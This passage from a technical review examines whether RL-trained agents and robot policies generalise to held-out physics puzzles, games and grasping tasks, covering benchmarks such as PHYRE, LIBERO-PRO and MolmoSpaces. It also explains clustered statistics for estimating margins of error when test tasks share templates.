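Training on a variety of games may have taught the agents something general about motion, but a larger training set is also more likely to contain a near-copy of a held-out game. Console libraries include many sequels and versions of the same game for different machines. If a platform game is in the test set and its sequel is in the training set, the test is closer to local generalisation than its design suggests. Researchers could check this by reporting each held-out game's score alongside its similarity to the closest training game.

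Another comparison used 200 training games and 20 validation games that the models had not trained on. It gives some idea of what each part of the method adds, presumably on the validation games:

| Training | Survival | Curiosity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 2.14 | 0.89 |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.79 | 1.23 |
| GRPO without the predictor | 0.95 | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| Full method | 0.76 | 2.77 | 1.34 |

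The untrained model's utility was only 0.18 in the main comparison, so the scales must differ, and these scores are best compared only with each other. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for about three quarters of the gain in utility and produced the highest survival score. The predictor added most to curiosity.

The agent may also have had help with the controls. It normally translates codes into button presses with a separate lookup table for each game, which Zhang and colleagues built from human play and short calibration sessions. They say they used no calibration for the held-out games but reused the same translation system. If the tables for those games came from human play, the agent did not have to discover what the buttons do, which is an important part of learning a new game.

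### A rule, a search habit or a familiar format?

An agent could score higher by searching better, without knowing any physics. Suppose a puzzle has 27 possible actions, of which one works, and resets after every failure. An agent that guesses at random has a 43 per cent chance of finding the solution in 15 attempts, while one that never repeats a failed action has a 56 per cent chance (15/27).

The I-PHYRE scores suggest that Xu and colleagues' models learned such a habit. After GRPO training, the policy solved 13 per cent of the games on its first attempt, compared with 32 per cent for the untrained model, but it solved 90 per cent within ten attempts. Avoiding repetition probably can't fully explain this later success, because there are many possible removal times. The policy also seems to have learned how to correct a failed plan, which may involve some understanding of why the plan failed.

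First-attempt scores on the held-out games would make the results easier to interpret, but they exist only for Pooltool, where winning on the first attempt is mostly luck. The rate of invalid answers from each model would also help. In the tower study, invalid answers lowered some scores a great deal, so practice in giving structured answers could by itself produce a sizeable gain.

Training a control model could separate these explanations. Its puzzles would have the same images and answer formats as PHYRE, but arbitrary outcomes, so that a ball might float upwards or pass through a wall. This training could teach the model to give valid answers and learn from failure, but not how real objects move. If the control model improved as much on Angry Birds as the model trained on PHYRE, learning physics would not explain the improvement.

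Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence about physics. They trained networks to predict what happens in games with one dominant mechanism, such as gravity, and tested them on unseen games. Predictions were usually better when the new game had the same mechanism, and transfer was often negative when the physics differed. This fits the idea that the networks learned regularities of motion. But games built around gravity also tend to look alike and belong to the same genres, so familiar images could explain part of the effect.

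The evidence for the action codes is weaker. On ten unseen games, predictions based on the codes had a slightly lower squared error (0.040) than those based on button presses (0.043) or verbal descriptions of actions (0.042). However, their absolute error was the highest of the three.

### Games the model may already know

A game held out of these training stages may still appear in a model's pretraining data. Angry Birds and Cut the Rope are famous, and the web has many screenshots, walkthroughs and tips for them. DeepPHY uses levels from the original games, and its Angry Birds prompt includes the game's name and the advice that yellow birds work well against wood and blue birds against glass or ice. Many of the console games are decades old, and a sample prompt by Zhang and colleagues includes the game's name and a list of what each button does.

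Exposure to these games in pretraining was clearly not enough for success. Before training, Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model performed close to chance on both Angry Birds and Cut the Rope. When DeepPHY's developers showed two larger models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a picture from Cut the Rope, neither could say how the ropes were connected. After a hint that ropes usually run between the pins and the candy, Gemini answered correctly, but o3 still didn't.

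But a low score before training doesn't rule out prior knowledge. Practice on PHYRE may have taught the model to use facts about Angry Birds that it already had, much as the tower model's internal activity contained information about stability that its answers did not reflect. The improvement would then come from using old knowledge rather than from applying a rule learned on PHYRE to an unfamiliar game.

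New levels would prevent a model from recalling particular solutions, but it could still use general advice about the game. To test whether it does, researchers could change the rules without mentioning the change in the prompt, for example by making blue birds strong against wood and yellow birds strong against ice. A model that relies on what it has read would keep choosing the old targets, while one that learns from its failed shots should adjust. For Game-to-Unseen, Zhang and colleagues could start by comparing scores on famous and obscure held-out games in the data they already have.

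## Robot manipulation: new scenes against new objects

A robot that has learned to pick up a box in one kitchen may next have to pick up a box in another kitchen, or a wine bottle it has never practised with. A test on whole new games mixes such changes, but a robot simulator can vary them separately. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on up to 144 picking tasks. The policy improved in new scenes and with new objects, but mainly with objects shaped like those it had practised on. Most robot policies learn from demonstrations instead. Several of them score above 90 per cent on the popular LIBERO benchmark, yet fail almost every time when an object starts in a different position.

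### Why LIBERO scores are so high

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents 130 tasks for simulated robot arms, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. They are meant for studying lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should use what it learned earlier without forgetting it. Each "task" is one instruction in one setting, with small differences in where the objects start, so it is closer to a template than to a single level.

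People steered the robot through each task 50 times. Liu and colleagues then trained policies on the recordings by behavioural cloning, which trains a network to output the action the person took in each recorded situation. They chose this method because reinforcement learning is difficult when the only reward comes at the end of a task.

Developers of vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, adopted LIBERO for another purpose. They train a model on demonstrations of certain tasks and test it on the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, wrote down what differs between training and test. Let l be the instruction, W the visual surroundings, O the objects, R₀ their starting arrangement and G the condition for success. A test task then has

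l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G and R₀′ ≈ R₀.

Only the starting arrangement changes, and people can hardly see the difference, so a high score is evidence of local generalisation at most.

### Moving the salad dressing

LIBERO-PRO changes one part of a task at a time, much as CausalWorld does. An object may get a new colour, texture or size, or a new position. The instruction may have new wording, or the task may have a new target or goal. (A fifth kind of change, to the surroundings, is missing from most published comparisons.)

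Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, compared their own policy with earlier ones on these tests. Phoenix predicts future camera images along with the robot's actions. The closest competitor on average was the policy from *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026). These are success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Object's appearance | Position | Wording | Task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
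| OpenVLA | 93.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 47.6 |
| π0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 45.3 |
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 20.8 | 95.8 | 0.8 | 53.3 |
| Continuous Reasoning | 84.6 | 39.3 | 94.9 | 37.1 | 64.0 |
| Phoenix | 91.3 | 42.6 | 98.5 | 33.6 | 66.5 |

A policy can score high on reworded instructions by ignoring them, so the high scores for wording don't show that these policies understand language. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket with a string of random letters, the robot still picked up the salad dressing. A policy that ignores its instructions fails when they specify a new task, which fits the zeros in the task column.

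The robot also reached for the usual spot when the researchers removed the bottle, and it grasped a can of alphabet soup when they put one there instead. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. These policies resemble the angle policy from the shelf example, which launched the bird at a remembered position. The demonstrations always showed the bottle in nearly the same place, so training did little to teach the policies to locate it.

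A policy that replays its training movements can pass the appearance and wording tests, and will average nearly 50 per cent without adapting. That is a better baseline than zero for Phoenix's 66.5 per cent. On the position and task tests, which require different movements, Phoenix averages 38 per cent, π0.5 11 per cent and OpenVLA zero. Policies have clearly improved since 2025, but they still fail most of these tests.

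All the policies in the table adapted to LIBERO by imitating demonstrations. Their failures are evidence about imitation from narrow data, and we can infer little from them about what reinforcement learning would produce.

### Up to 144 picking tasks

Korniak and colleagues started from π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and let it practise in MolmoSpaces, a large collection of simulated indoor environments. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (*MolmoSpaces*, 2026) built the collection because tests on physical robots can't cover enough different rooms and objects. In the MolmoSpaces picking tasks, the robot has to grasp and lift an object. There are 18 kinds of object, each available in 55 or 56 scenes. Korniak and colleagues use "task" to mean one object in one scene.

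They built five training sets, each of which contains the objects and scenes of the smaller ones:

| Tasks | Objects | Scenes per object | Objects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Box or spatula |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Box and spatula |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | Cup, tissue paper |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | Boiler, ladle, pot, spoon |
| 144 | 12 | 12 | Salt or pepper shaker, soap dispenser, mug, fruit or vegetable |

The one-task result is an average over four separate training runs, two with boxes and two with spatulas.

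After training, each policy went through two tests. In the unseen-scene test, it had to pick up each of its training objects in eight new scenes. In the unseen-object test, it had to pick up six objects that were not in any training set (an atomiser, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a remote control and a wine bottle), again in eight scenes each.

Before practice, π0.5 succeeded about 30 per cent of the time on every training set and on both tests. If its success later differs between the two tests, that is unlikely to be because one was much harder for the policy from the start. PHYRE and Phy-Q lack this control.

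However, policies trained on more tasks also had more practice, so their better scores could come from either the variety of tasks or the number of attempts. The robot made 20 attempts at each task in each of ten rounds, which gave a policy 200 attempts to learn from with one task and 12,800 with 64 tasks. For the methods that learn a value function, the largest set had 15 rounds, or 43,200 attempts.

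### Three ways to learn from practice

Korniak and colleagues compared three methods. Each alternates between attempts at the training tasks and updates to a network.

The simplest method, filtered supervised fine-tuning, is a form of self-imitation. It discards failed attempts and trains the policy to reproduce its own successful ones.

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged and trains a second network, the value function. This network estimates Q(s, a, c), the expected return after the robot takes action a in situation s of task c. At each decision, the robot samples 32 short movement sequences from the policy and carries out the first part of the one with the highest estimate.

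The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds, and each later reward counts for 0.5 per cent less than the one before. If success comes after n steps, the return is

−(1 − 0.995ⁿ) / (1 − 0.995).

This is about −44 for success after 50 steps, −79 after 100 steps, and −200 if the robot never succeeds. An accurate value function would therefore assign a higher value to a firm grasp than to a clumsy one that needs a second try, and the lowest value to knocking the object off the table.

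The value function learns by adjusting its estimate towards

r + γV(s′, c),

where r is the reward just received, γ is 0.995 and V(s′, c) is the estimated value of the situation that followed. Failed attempts are useful here because they show which movements lead to poor situations.

The third method, off-policy generative policy optimisation (OGPO), uses the value function to train the policy. Like GRPO in the block-tower study, it compares a group of outputs, here 32 movement sequences for one recorded situation, and makes the better ones more likely. The value function estimates how good each sequence is, so the robot doesn't have to carry out all 32. OGPO also imitates successful attempts to keep training stable. In the final test, the policy proposes only one sequence, and the value function isn't used to select between candidates.

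### From forgetting to improvement

After practice on a single task, the policies improved slightly at best in unseen scenes and did worse on unseen objects than π0.5 had before practice. This forgetting is easy to overlook because success on the training task rose.

With more training tasks, best-of-N and OGPO began to improve on both tests. The largest gains over the original policy were 58 percentage points in unseen scenes and 39 on unseen objects, which raised success rates from about 30 per cent to roughly 88 and 68 per cent.

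Self-imitation also improved on its training tasks but gained much less elsewhere. With several training tasks, OGPO beat self-imitation by 43 to 50 points on those tasks, and best-of-N beat it by 15 to 21. Part of OGPO's and best-of-N's lead on new objects may therefore come from having learned the training tasks better.

Another complication in comparing self-imitation with OGPO is that self-imitation changed all the weights in π0.5, while OGPO changed only the part that produces movements. When Korniak and colleagues limited self-imitation to the same part, performance on unseen objects fell by 2.2 points instead of 10.6, but performance on the training tasks then barely improved. Changing fewer weights can explain why OGPO caused less forgetting, but not its large gains.

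### Why new objects teach more than new scenes

In the main experiment, the number of objects and the number of scenes increase together. To separate their effects, Korniak and colleagues trained some policies on boxes in up to 16 scenes and others on up to eight objects with one scene each. They tested both groups on boxes in eight unseen scenes and on eight unseen objects.

Training on more box scenes improved performance with boxes in new scenes. As the number of training scenes rose from one to 16, best-of-N gained 36.5 points on this test and self-imitation gained 31. But even with 16 scenes, OGPO hardly exceeded the original policy on unseen objects. With eight training objects, it exceeded the original policy on both the new-scene and unseen-object tests.

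The fairest comparison is between training on eight scenes of one object and training on eight objects in one scene each, since both give the robot the same number of tasks and attempts. The robot trained on eight scenes scored 6.6 points higher in the unseen-scene test, and the robot trained on eight objects scored 9.4 points higher in the unseen-object test, though these figures appear to be for best-of-N. More practice can't explain these differences, so the kind of variety matters as well as the amount.

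A new scene mostly changes the camera image, because the counter, lighting and clutter differ, but the robot can still grasp the box in much the same way. A value function that has learned to recognise fingers on either side of a box will give good estimates in all 16 scenes, but training on the box won't correct its errors on other objects, such as forks. A new object also changes the movement the robot has to make. A spatula lies flat and has a thin handle, while a cup has a rim and an opening, so a policy trained on both can't rely on one grasp.

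That explains why varied objects help with new objects. They probably also help with new scenes because the set of eight objects seems to have varied the scene along with the object, giving each object its own scene, while the set of eight box scenes varied only the scene. Training on eight objects in a single room would show how much the objects contribute by themselves.

### A rule for grasping, or interpolation between shapes?

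One rule for grasping, stated in terms of objects and forces, is to put the fingers on opposite sides of a part that fits between them, close them, and lift once the grip is firm. This rule covers boxes, forks and bottles, so a policy that had learned it should have improved on all six unseen objects.

The results were much less even. Success rates for the atomiser and the wine bottle, in per cent, were:

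| Object | Method | 64 training tasks | 144 training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomiser | Best-of-N | 29 | 42 |
| Atomiser | OGPO | 42 | 58 |
| Wine bottle | Best-of-N | 24 | 44 |
| Wine bottle | OGPO | 9 | 12 |

On wine bottles, OGPO and self-imitation both performed far worse than the original policy. If the 39-point average gain is for OGPO with 144 tasks, OGPO must have succeeded with the other four objects about 84 per cent of the time. The average would then include very high success rates on some shapes and near failure on wine bottles.

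Korniak and colleagues think transfer depends on similarity. With OGPO, success on forks and knives rose sharply between one and four training tasks, when every policy trained on spatulas, and had levelled off by 64. Success on the atomiser improved once the training set included soap dispensers and shakers, which look somewhat like bottles. But the largest training set also had more scenes per object and more than three times as many attempts, so the bottle-like objects may not explain all of the improvement.

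A smaller experiment by Korniak and colleagues gives cleaner evidence. They trained policies on either a box or a spatula and tested them on a knife. With best-of-N and OGPO, practice with the spatula helped more than the same amount of practice with the box. Self-imitation did not show this pattern.

These results look more like interpolation between shapes than a single rule for grasping. Interpolation still takes more than memory, because a fork is thinner than a spatula and the robot has to place its fingers accordingly. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, "fork" is a new value of an unordered factor. But grasping depends mostly on width, thickness and height, and on those measures a fork may be close to the spatulas, spoons and ladles from training. The policy could also have learned several narrower rules, such as one for flat utensils and another for containers with a rim.

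"Unseen" also means only that the object did not appear during practice in MolmoSpaces. Before that practice, π0.5 had learned from a large collection of demonstrations and could already pick up the six objects 29 per cent of the time on average. Reinforcement learning may only have made an existing skill more reliable.

Holding out one family of shapes at a time would be a stricter test. Researchers could train one policy on everything except flat utensils and another on everything except bottle-like objects, with equal numbers of tasks. They could also train a policy directly on wine bottles to find out how well the gripper can handle them. Recording where the fingers closed would show whether the failed attempts used a grasp suited to another object.

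### What the value function carries over

Best-of-N gives the clearest evidence of where the transfer comes from. The policy's weights never change, so any improvement on a new object must come from choosing better among movements that π0.5 could already propose. If 5 per cent of its proposals are good, a group of 32 has an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³²) of containing at least one. A value function that can identify good proposals can therefore greatly raise the success rate.

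The value function receives π0.5's internal summary of the camera images and the instruction, not the images themselves, together with the robot's joint positions and the proposed movements. If π0.5 represents a knife and a spatula in similar ways, estimates learned on spatulas will partly carry over to knives. This may be why learning transfers between objects of similar shape, though Korniak and colleagues didn't measure how similar the summaries are.

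With 144 tasks, best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged, reached 44 per cent on the wine bottle, while OGPO reached 12. This may be because OGPO made certain grasps so likely that the policy rarely produced the ones that suit a bottle. The same specialisation helped with forks. Training the policy seems to produce larger gains on objects similar to the training objects and larger losses on very different ones.

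In another experiment, Korniak and colleagues took a value function trained on the 64-task set and continued training it on new tasks. It started well ahead of an untrained value function, but it lost its lead after one round of practice and then fell behind. The earlier training was useful immediately but didn't speed up later learning. The researchers suggest that long training may have made the network less able to change.

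### No transfer in LIBERO

Korniak and colleagues repeated part of the study with LIBERO. They trained self-imitation and best-of-N on up to 64 tasks and tested them on 25 others, on which the original policy succeeded 27 per cent of the time. Neither method improved performance on the unseen tasks. Self-imitation caused considerable forgetting, while best-of-N caused very little.

In MolmoSpaces, every task is to grasp something and lift it. LIBERO's unseen tasks often differ from its training tasks in arrangement, movement and goal. For example, a robot that has practised putting bowls on plates has learned little about opening a drawer. The number of training tasks therefore matters less than whether they resemble the test tasks.

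Best-of-N also barely improved on its training tasks when it had 64 of them, so the lack of transfer may be partly because its value function had hardly learned those tasks. The LIBERO experiment didn't include OGPO, the strongest method in MolmoSpaces.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Liu, Gao and colleagues (not the LIBERO group) had earlier compared reinforcement learning with imitation more directly in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). They trained OpenVLA to put an object on a plate, using 16 objects and 16 table designs. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, enough that adding more no longer helped. The other began with 140 demonstrations and then learned by trial and error with PPO.

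These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| New table designs | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| New wording | 67.2 | 89.1 |
| Nine new objects | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| New positions of object and plate | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| New starting pose of the robot | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 |

Reinforcement learning did better than imitation in every row, but this includes training conditions, so the drops from there are more informative. On new tables, imitation lost 6 points and reinforcement learning lost 9. On new objects, imitation lost 33 and reinforcement learning lost 22. With a new starting pose, imitation lost 44 and reinforcement learning lost 14. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the drop most when the robot had to move differently, and did not reduce it when only the table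 changed.

Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught the robot a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object, but their grasping figures only partly support this. With new objects, the share of attempts in which the robot grasped the correct object fell by about the same amount after both kinds of training, from 92 to 82 per cent after imitation and from 97 to 88 per cent after reinforcement learning. The two versions differed more after the grasp. The robot trained by imitation often kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding, while the one trained by reinforcement learning lifted the object and finished the task.

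Much of the advantage may therefore lie in recovering from unusual situations. The motion planner's demonstrations probably contained no failed grasps or objects that suddenly moved, so the imitating policy had no examples of how to respond. Demonstrations that included mistakes and corrections might have narrowed the difference.

Korniak and colleagues' self-imitation method learns from the robot's own attempts, as reinforcement learning does, but discards the failures. It transferred much less than the methods with a value function. Practice in the robot's own environment therefore doesn't fully explain those methods' better transfer, and information from failures seems to matter too. Liu and colleagues used a single set of training conditions, so we can't tell from their study how the advantage changes with the number of objects.

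### New tasks against new robot bodies

Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Drives Reuse*, held out tasks and robot bodies separately. In their system, a language model controls the robot by writing short programs that call shared skills, such as picking up an object. After each batch of attempts, a language model examines the failures and revises the skills. The system keeps a revision only if it improves success or efficiency without lowering success on any case checked. The system learns by trial and error, but no network weights change, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

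With GPT-6 Astra as the language model, the system learned from 180 tasks across three benchmarks and six robot bodies. On RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, it succeeded in 90.0 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks with new starting conditions. On ten unfamiliar tasks, it succeeded in 88.5 per cent of attempts with four robots it had used in training, and in 74.0 per cent on the same tasks with a new robot.

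A new body was harder for this system than a new task. Harder tasks can't explain the drop to 74 per cent, because the tasks were the same, though the score comes from only 50 attempts and has a margin of error of about 12 points. The new robot was quite similar to one from training, and the researchers wrote the software that connects the shared skills to its motors. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the system could work out how to control an unfamiliar body.

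The small difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is harder to interpret because the tasks differed. On RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, the same system scored 31 per cent on familiar tasks and 44 per cent on unfamiliar ones, presumably because the unfamiliar ones were easier. On the unfamiliar RoboTwin tasks, the system had reached 82.5 per cent after the first of three passes through the training tasks, so the later revisions added only 6 points.

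Wang and colleagues also report scores on LIBERO-PRO, but they used a different selection of its tests than Zheng and colleagues did. A policy called X-VLA scores 96 per cent in Wang's comparison and averages 46 per cent in Zheng's. A LIBERO-PRO score is hard to interpret unless the study states which changes it tested.

### From simulation to physical robots

Korniak et al., Liu et al. and Wang et al. worked entirely in simulation. Grasping depends on friction, on how surfaces deform and on small errors in the robot's position, which simulators reproduce only roughly. A policy trained over thousands of attempts in one simulator may come to rely on how that simulator models contact. The tests can't detect this because the unseen objects and scenes come from the same simulator.

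Success on physical robots is often much lower. Zheng and colleagues also tested policies on 18 real tasks, using three kinds of robot arm and 100 training demonstrations per task. Phoenix succeeded in 30.0 per cent of attempts and π0.5 in 12.8 per cent. These tasks include precise alignment and long sequences of steps, so the scores aren't comparable with those for picking up a fork, but they show that such policies are far from reliable outside a simulator.

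Repeating the MolmoSpaces study on real hardware would take a long time. At one minute per attempt, a single robot would need 30 days of continuous operation to make the 43,200 attempts for the largest training set. Someone would also have to put the objects back after each attempt and judge whether it had succeeded. A fleet of robots could share the work. A smaller experiment, with eight physical objects in one scene each and one object in eight scenes, would be enough to check whether varied objects still help more than varied rooms.

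## When a gap between the two scores shows that no rule was learned

A generalisation gap is evidence that an agent has not learned a physical rule only if nothing else explains the gap. An agent that has learned the right rule can still have a large gap if the test tasks are harder or use a new answer format. An agent can have almost no gap without having learned any rule. The test also needs enough templates, because 500 tasks from five templates can carry less information than 20 unrelated tasks.

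### The tests side by side

The tests differ in almost every respect that affects how to read a gap:

| Test | Held out | Kept the same | Attempts | Learning during the test | Score by chance or without the skill | Human or untrained control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE, one ball | 5 of 25 templates | Physics and type of goal | Up to 100 | Some agents | 13.0 AUCCESS (random) | None |
| Phy-Q | 1 to 4 templates per scenario | Physical rule | 1 for learners, 5 for people | No | 4.3% (random) | 20 people |
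| CausalWorld | New range for one property | All other properties | 1 episode | No | Depends on the goal shape | Left to each study |
| I-PHYRE | 30 games in three groups | Density and friction | 1 for agents, 5 for people | No | 6 of 30 games (random) | 46 people |
| Block towers | Other questions | Block size and camera angle | 1 | No | 50% on stability | Untrained model; people on photographs |
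| DeepPHY | Four whole games | No particular rule | Varies by game | Weights fixed, but the model sees its failures | 11 to 48% (random) | Untrained model |
| Game-to-Unseen | 50 whole games | No particular rule | Varies by game | No | Utility of 0 (random) | People, who set the top of the utility scale |
| LIBERO-PRO | One feature, such as position | Rest of the task | 1 | No | Nearly 50% (replayed movements) | None |
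| MolmoSpaces | 6 objects or 8 scenes | Grasping and lifting | 1 | No | About 30% (before practice) | Policy before practice |

The sizes of the gaps cannot be compared between rows, because a PHYRE agent that fails 20 times and then succeeds still earns part of the score, while a Phy-Q learner gets one attempt.

Untrained controls are most common in studies that start from pretrained models. The older networks had no information about the puzzles before training, so a random agent served much the same purpose.

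### Other explanations of a large gap

Xue and colleagues object that an agent may fail PHYRE's test templates because the rule they require was absent from training. To check, a researcher can train a second agent on the same number of templates, but replace one of them with a template that requires the missing rule. If the second agent passes the test templates, the first agent's failure was due to its training set.

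A gap between the two scores may arise because the test tasks are harder. Agents that trained on neither set, such as Phy-Q's hand-written agents, allow a rough correction for this, since their scores on the two sets can be compared. A random agent is less useful, because luck can solve some tasks that are hard to work out. The best reference is an agent trained on the held-out templates and tested on new tasks from them.

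**The agent can't express the solution.** Bakhtin and colleagues checked whether ball placements could solve the PHYRE tasks by simulating a large set of them for each task. Fewer than 100,000 placements were enough to include a solution for every one-ball task and for 95 per cent of two-ball tasks.

Their agents, however, ranked only 10,000 placements. Bakhtin and colleagues designed the two-ball tasks so that random guessing would need 100,000 attempts at most, on average. For a task at that limit, the chance that 10,000 random placements include a solution is

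1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10 per cent.

Even an agent that ranked placements perfectly would usually fail such a task. This limit applies to both familiar and unfamiliar templates, so it widens the gap only when the test set has a disproportionate number of the hardest templates. Phy-Q needs a similar check because its learners could choose only a launch angle.

**The answer format changed.** Scoring only the legal answers, as in the tower study, can favour easier images. Calculating upper and lower bounds on accuracy avoids that problem. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are illegal and it gets 75 per cent of the others right. Its accuracy would be 45 per cent if it had misjudged every image that it gave an illegal answer for, and 85 per cent if it had judged them all correctly. If the score on the training question lies within that range, the format alone could explain the gap.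 A few practice examples in the new format, on a subject unrelated to physics, would narrow the range.

**There were too few training templates to determine a rule.** If there are 20 possible shortcuts and each independently works in half of all templates, an average of 20 × 0.5³ = 2.5 will work in all three training templates, the number used in most Phy-Q scenarios. An agent could then earn full reward without learning the intended rule. With ten training templates, the average falls to 0.02, though real templates are less independent than this because the same designers draw them. Increasing the number of training templates while keeping the total number of tasks fixed tests this explanation. If the score on held-out templates rises, at least part of the gap came from having too few training templates.

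If a gap remains after these checks, the agent probably relies on something that the training templates share and the held-out templates lack. The agent could still have learned a rule, but a narrower one than the designers intended. Watching where the agent aims is a good way to find out. Looking inside the network has been less helpful so far. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared which parts of the image trained and untrained tower models attended to, but the results were too noisy to show reliable differences.

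### Other explanations of a small gap

The two scores can be close because both are near chance. Comparing them with the score of a random or fixed-answer agent given the same number of attempts will show whether this is so.

A pretrained model's score also needs to be compared with the same model's score before reinforcement learning, because these starting scores differ widely. In Pooltool, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL models without this training won 50 per cent of games within 15 shots with 3 billion parameters, 26.5 per cent with 7 billion and 18 per cent with 72 billion. After GRPO training on PHYRE and I-PHYRE, the 3-billion model won 55 per cent and the 7-billion model 69 per cent. The 3-billion model gained 5 points and the 7-billion model gained 42.5, although their final scores differ by 14.

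The untrained control can miss knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. As with Angry Birds, an unannounced rule change would help reveal this knowledge. One example is a slight tilt in gravity that the picture doesn't show.

The held-out test tasks may be near-copies of the training tasks even though they come from different templates. A researcher can check this by replaying, on each test task, the action that solved the most similar training task. If the replayed actions solve almost as many test tasks as the agent does, the agent's score doesn't show whether it learned a rule or memorised solutions.

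This method suits Virtual Tools, a puzzle game in which the player chooses one of three objects and places it in the scene. Melnik and colleagues report that 12 of its 20 training levels form pairs in which one level is a slightly modified version of the other. Replaying the solution to one level on its partner would show how small a change can make a memorised solution fail.

### Why templates are the sample

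Suppose an agent passes 200 of 500 test tasks, with 100 tasks from each of five held-out templates. If the 500 results were independent, its 40 per cent pass rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The agent may have passed nearly all the tasks in two templates and almost none in the other three, in which case the 500 tasks provide only about as much evidence as five independent results.

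The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are for tasks from the same template. It is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between templates. At ρ = 0, results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and at ρ = 1, all the tasks in a template have the same result.

Let σ² be the variance of a single result and m the number of tasks per template. The sum of the m results from one template has the variance

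mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²,

because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of tasks contributes a covariance of ρσ². With k templates, the variance of the average over all km tasks is therefore

(σ² / km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, which researchers in medicine and education use when patients share a clinic or students share a class. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information. For five templates of 100 tasks with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is

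1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7,

and the effective sample size is 500 / 30.7, or about 16. The margin of error grows from 4 points to about 24.

Generating more tasks from the same templates hardly helps. With 1,000 tasks per template, the effective sample size would be 17, and adding more tasks could never raise it above k/ρ. Spreading the original 500 tasks over 25 templates would raise the effective sample size to 75.

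A ρ of 0.3 would be high for groups of students, for which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a usual range of 0 to 0.2, but tasks from one template are probably more alike than students in one class. The spread of scores across PHYRE's folds gives a rough estimate of ρ, rough because the folds share templates and a new agent is trained for each. On unseen templates, the DQN solved 34.5 per cent of one-ball tasks within ten attempts, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points. If the tasks were independent, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points. The squared ratio of these standard deviations is 23, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.22.

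Whether templates or tasks are the sample also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision to adjust should follow from how researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment. Benchmark designers assign whole templates to training or testing, and a claim about broad generalisation covers untested templates, so the templates are the sample. If the claim were only about those five templates, the 500 tasks would be the sample, and it would be a large one.

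### Calculating the margin of error

Researchers don't have to guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which comes directly from the results. Let s_ic be the result of task i in template c, s̄ the overall average and n the number of tasks. Then

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄).

SE is the ordinary standard error. When the scores on two tasks from the same template are both above the average, or both below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the clustered standard error grows. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

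However, five templates are too few for this formula. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests for which they knew the true pass rate. With little data, the clustered formula's intervals missed the true rate too often. A Bayesian model that accounts for the grouping gave intervals of about the right width.

In this model, θ is the overall pass rate, and each template has its own pass rate drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ. A second parameter, d, sets how similar the templates' pass rates are, with ρ = 1/(d + 1). The computer draws many pairs of θ and d and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of passes in every template. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the weighted values of θ.

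### Resampling templates and training runs

Training adds another source of chance. Two runs that differ only in their training seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices, can produce agents with quite different scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied this with five algorithms on 26 Atari games, using 100 runs of each. (They call each game a task.)

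They recommend a stratified bootstrap. If there are ten runs per game, the computer draws ten scores at random for each game, putting each score back before the next draw, and averages all the drawn scores. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages. These ranges were good with as few as ten runs but too narrow with three.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which about 20 runs were necessary. That example uses only one environment, while Agarwal and colleagues pool results from 26 games, which probably explains the difference.

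The stratified bootstrap always keeps the same games. It estimates how much a score would change with new training runs, but not with new games or templates. To cover both, a researcher can arrange the results in a grid with a row for each training run and a column for each held-out template, and then:

1. draw as many rows as the grid has, with replacement;
2. draw as many columns as the grid has, with replacement;
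3. average the pass rates where the chosen rows and columns meet;
4. repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

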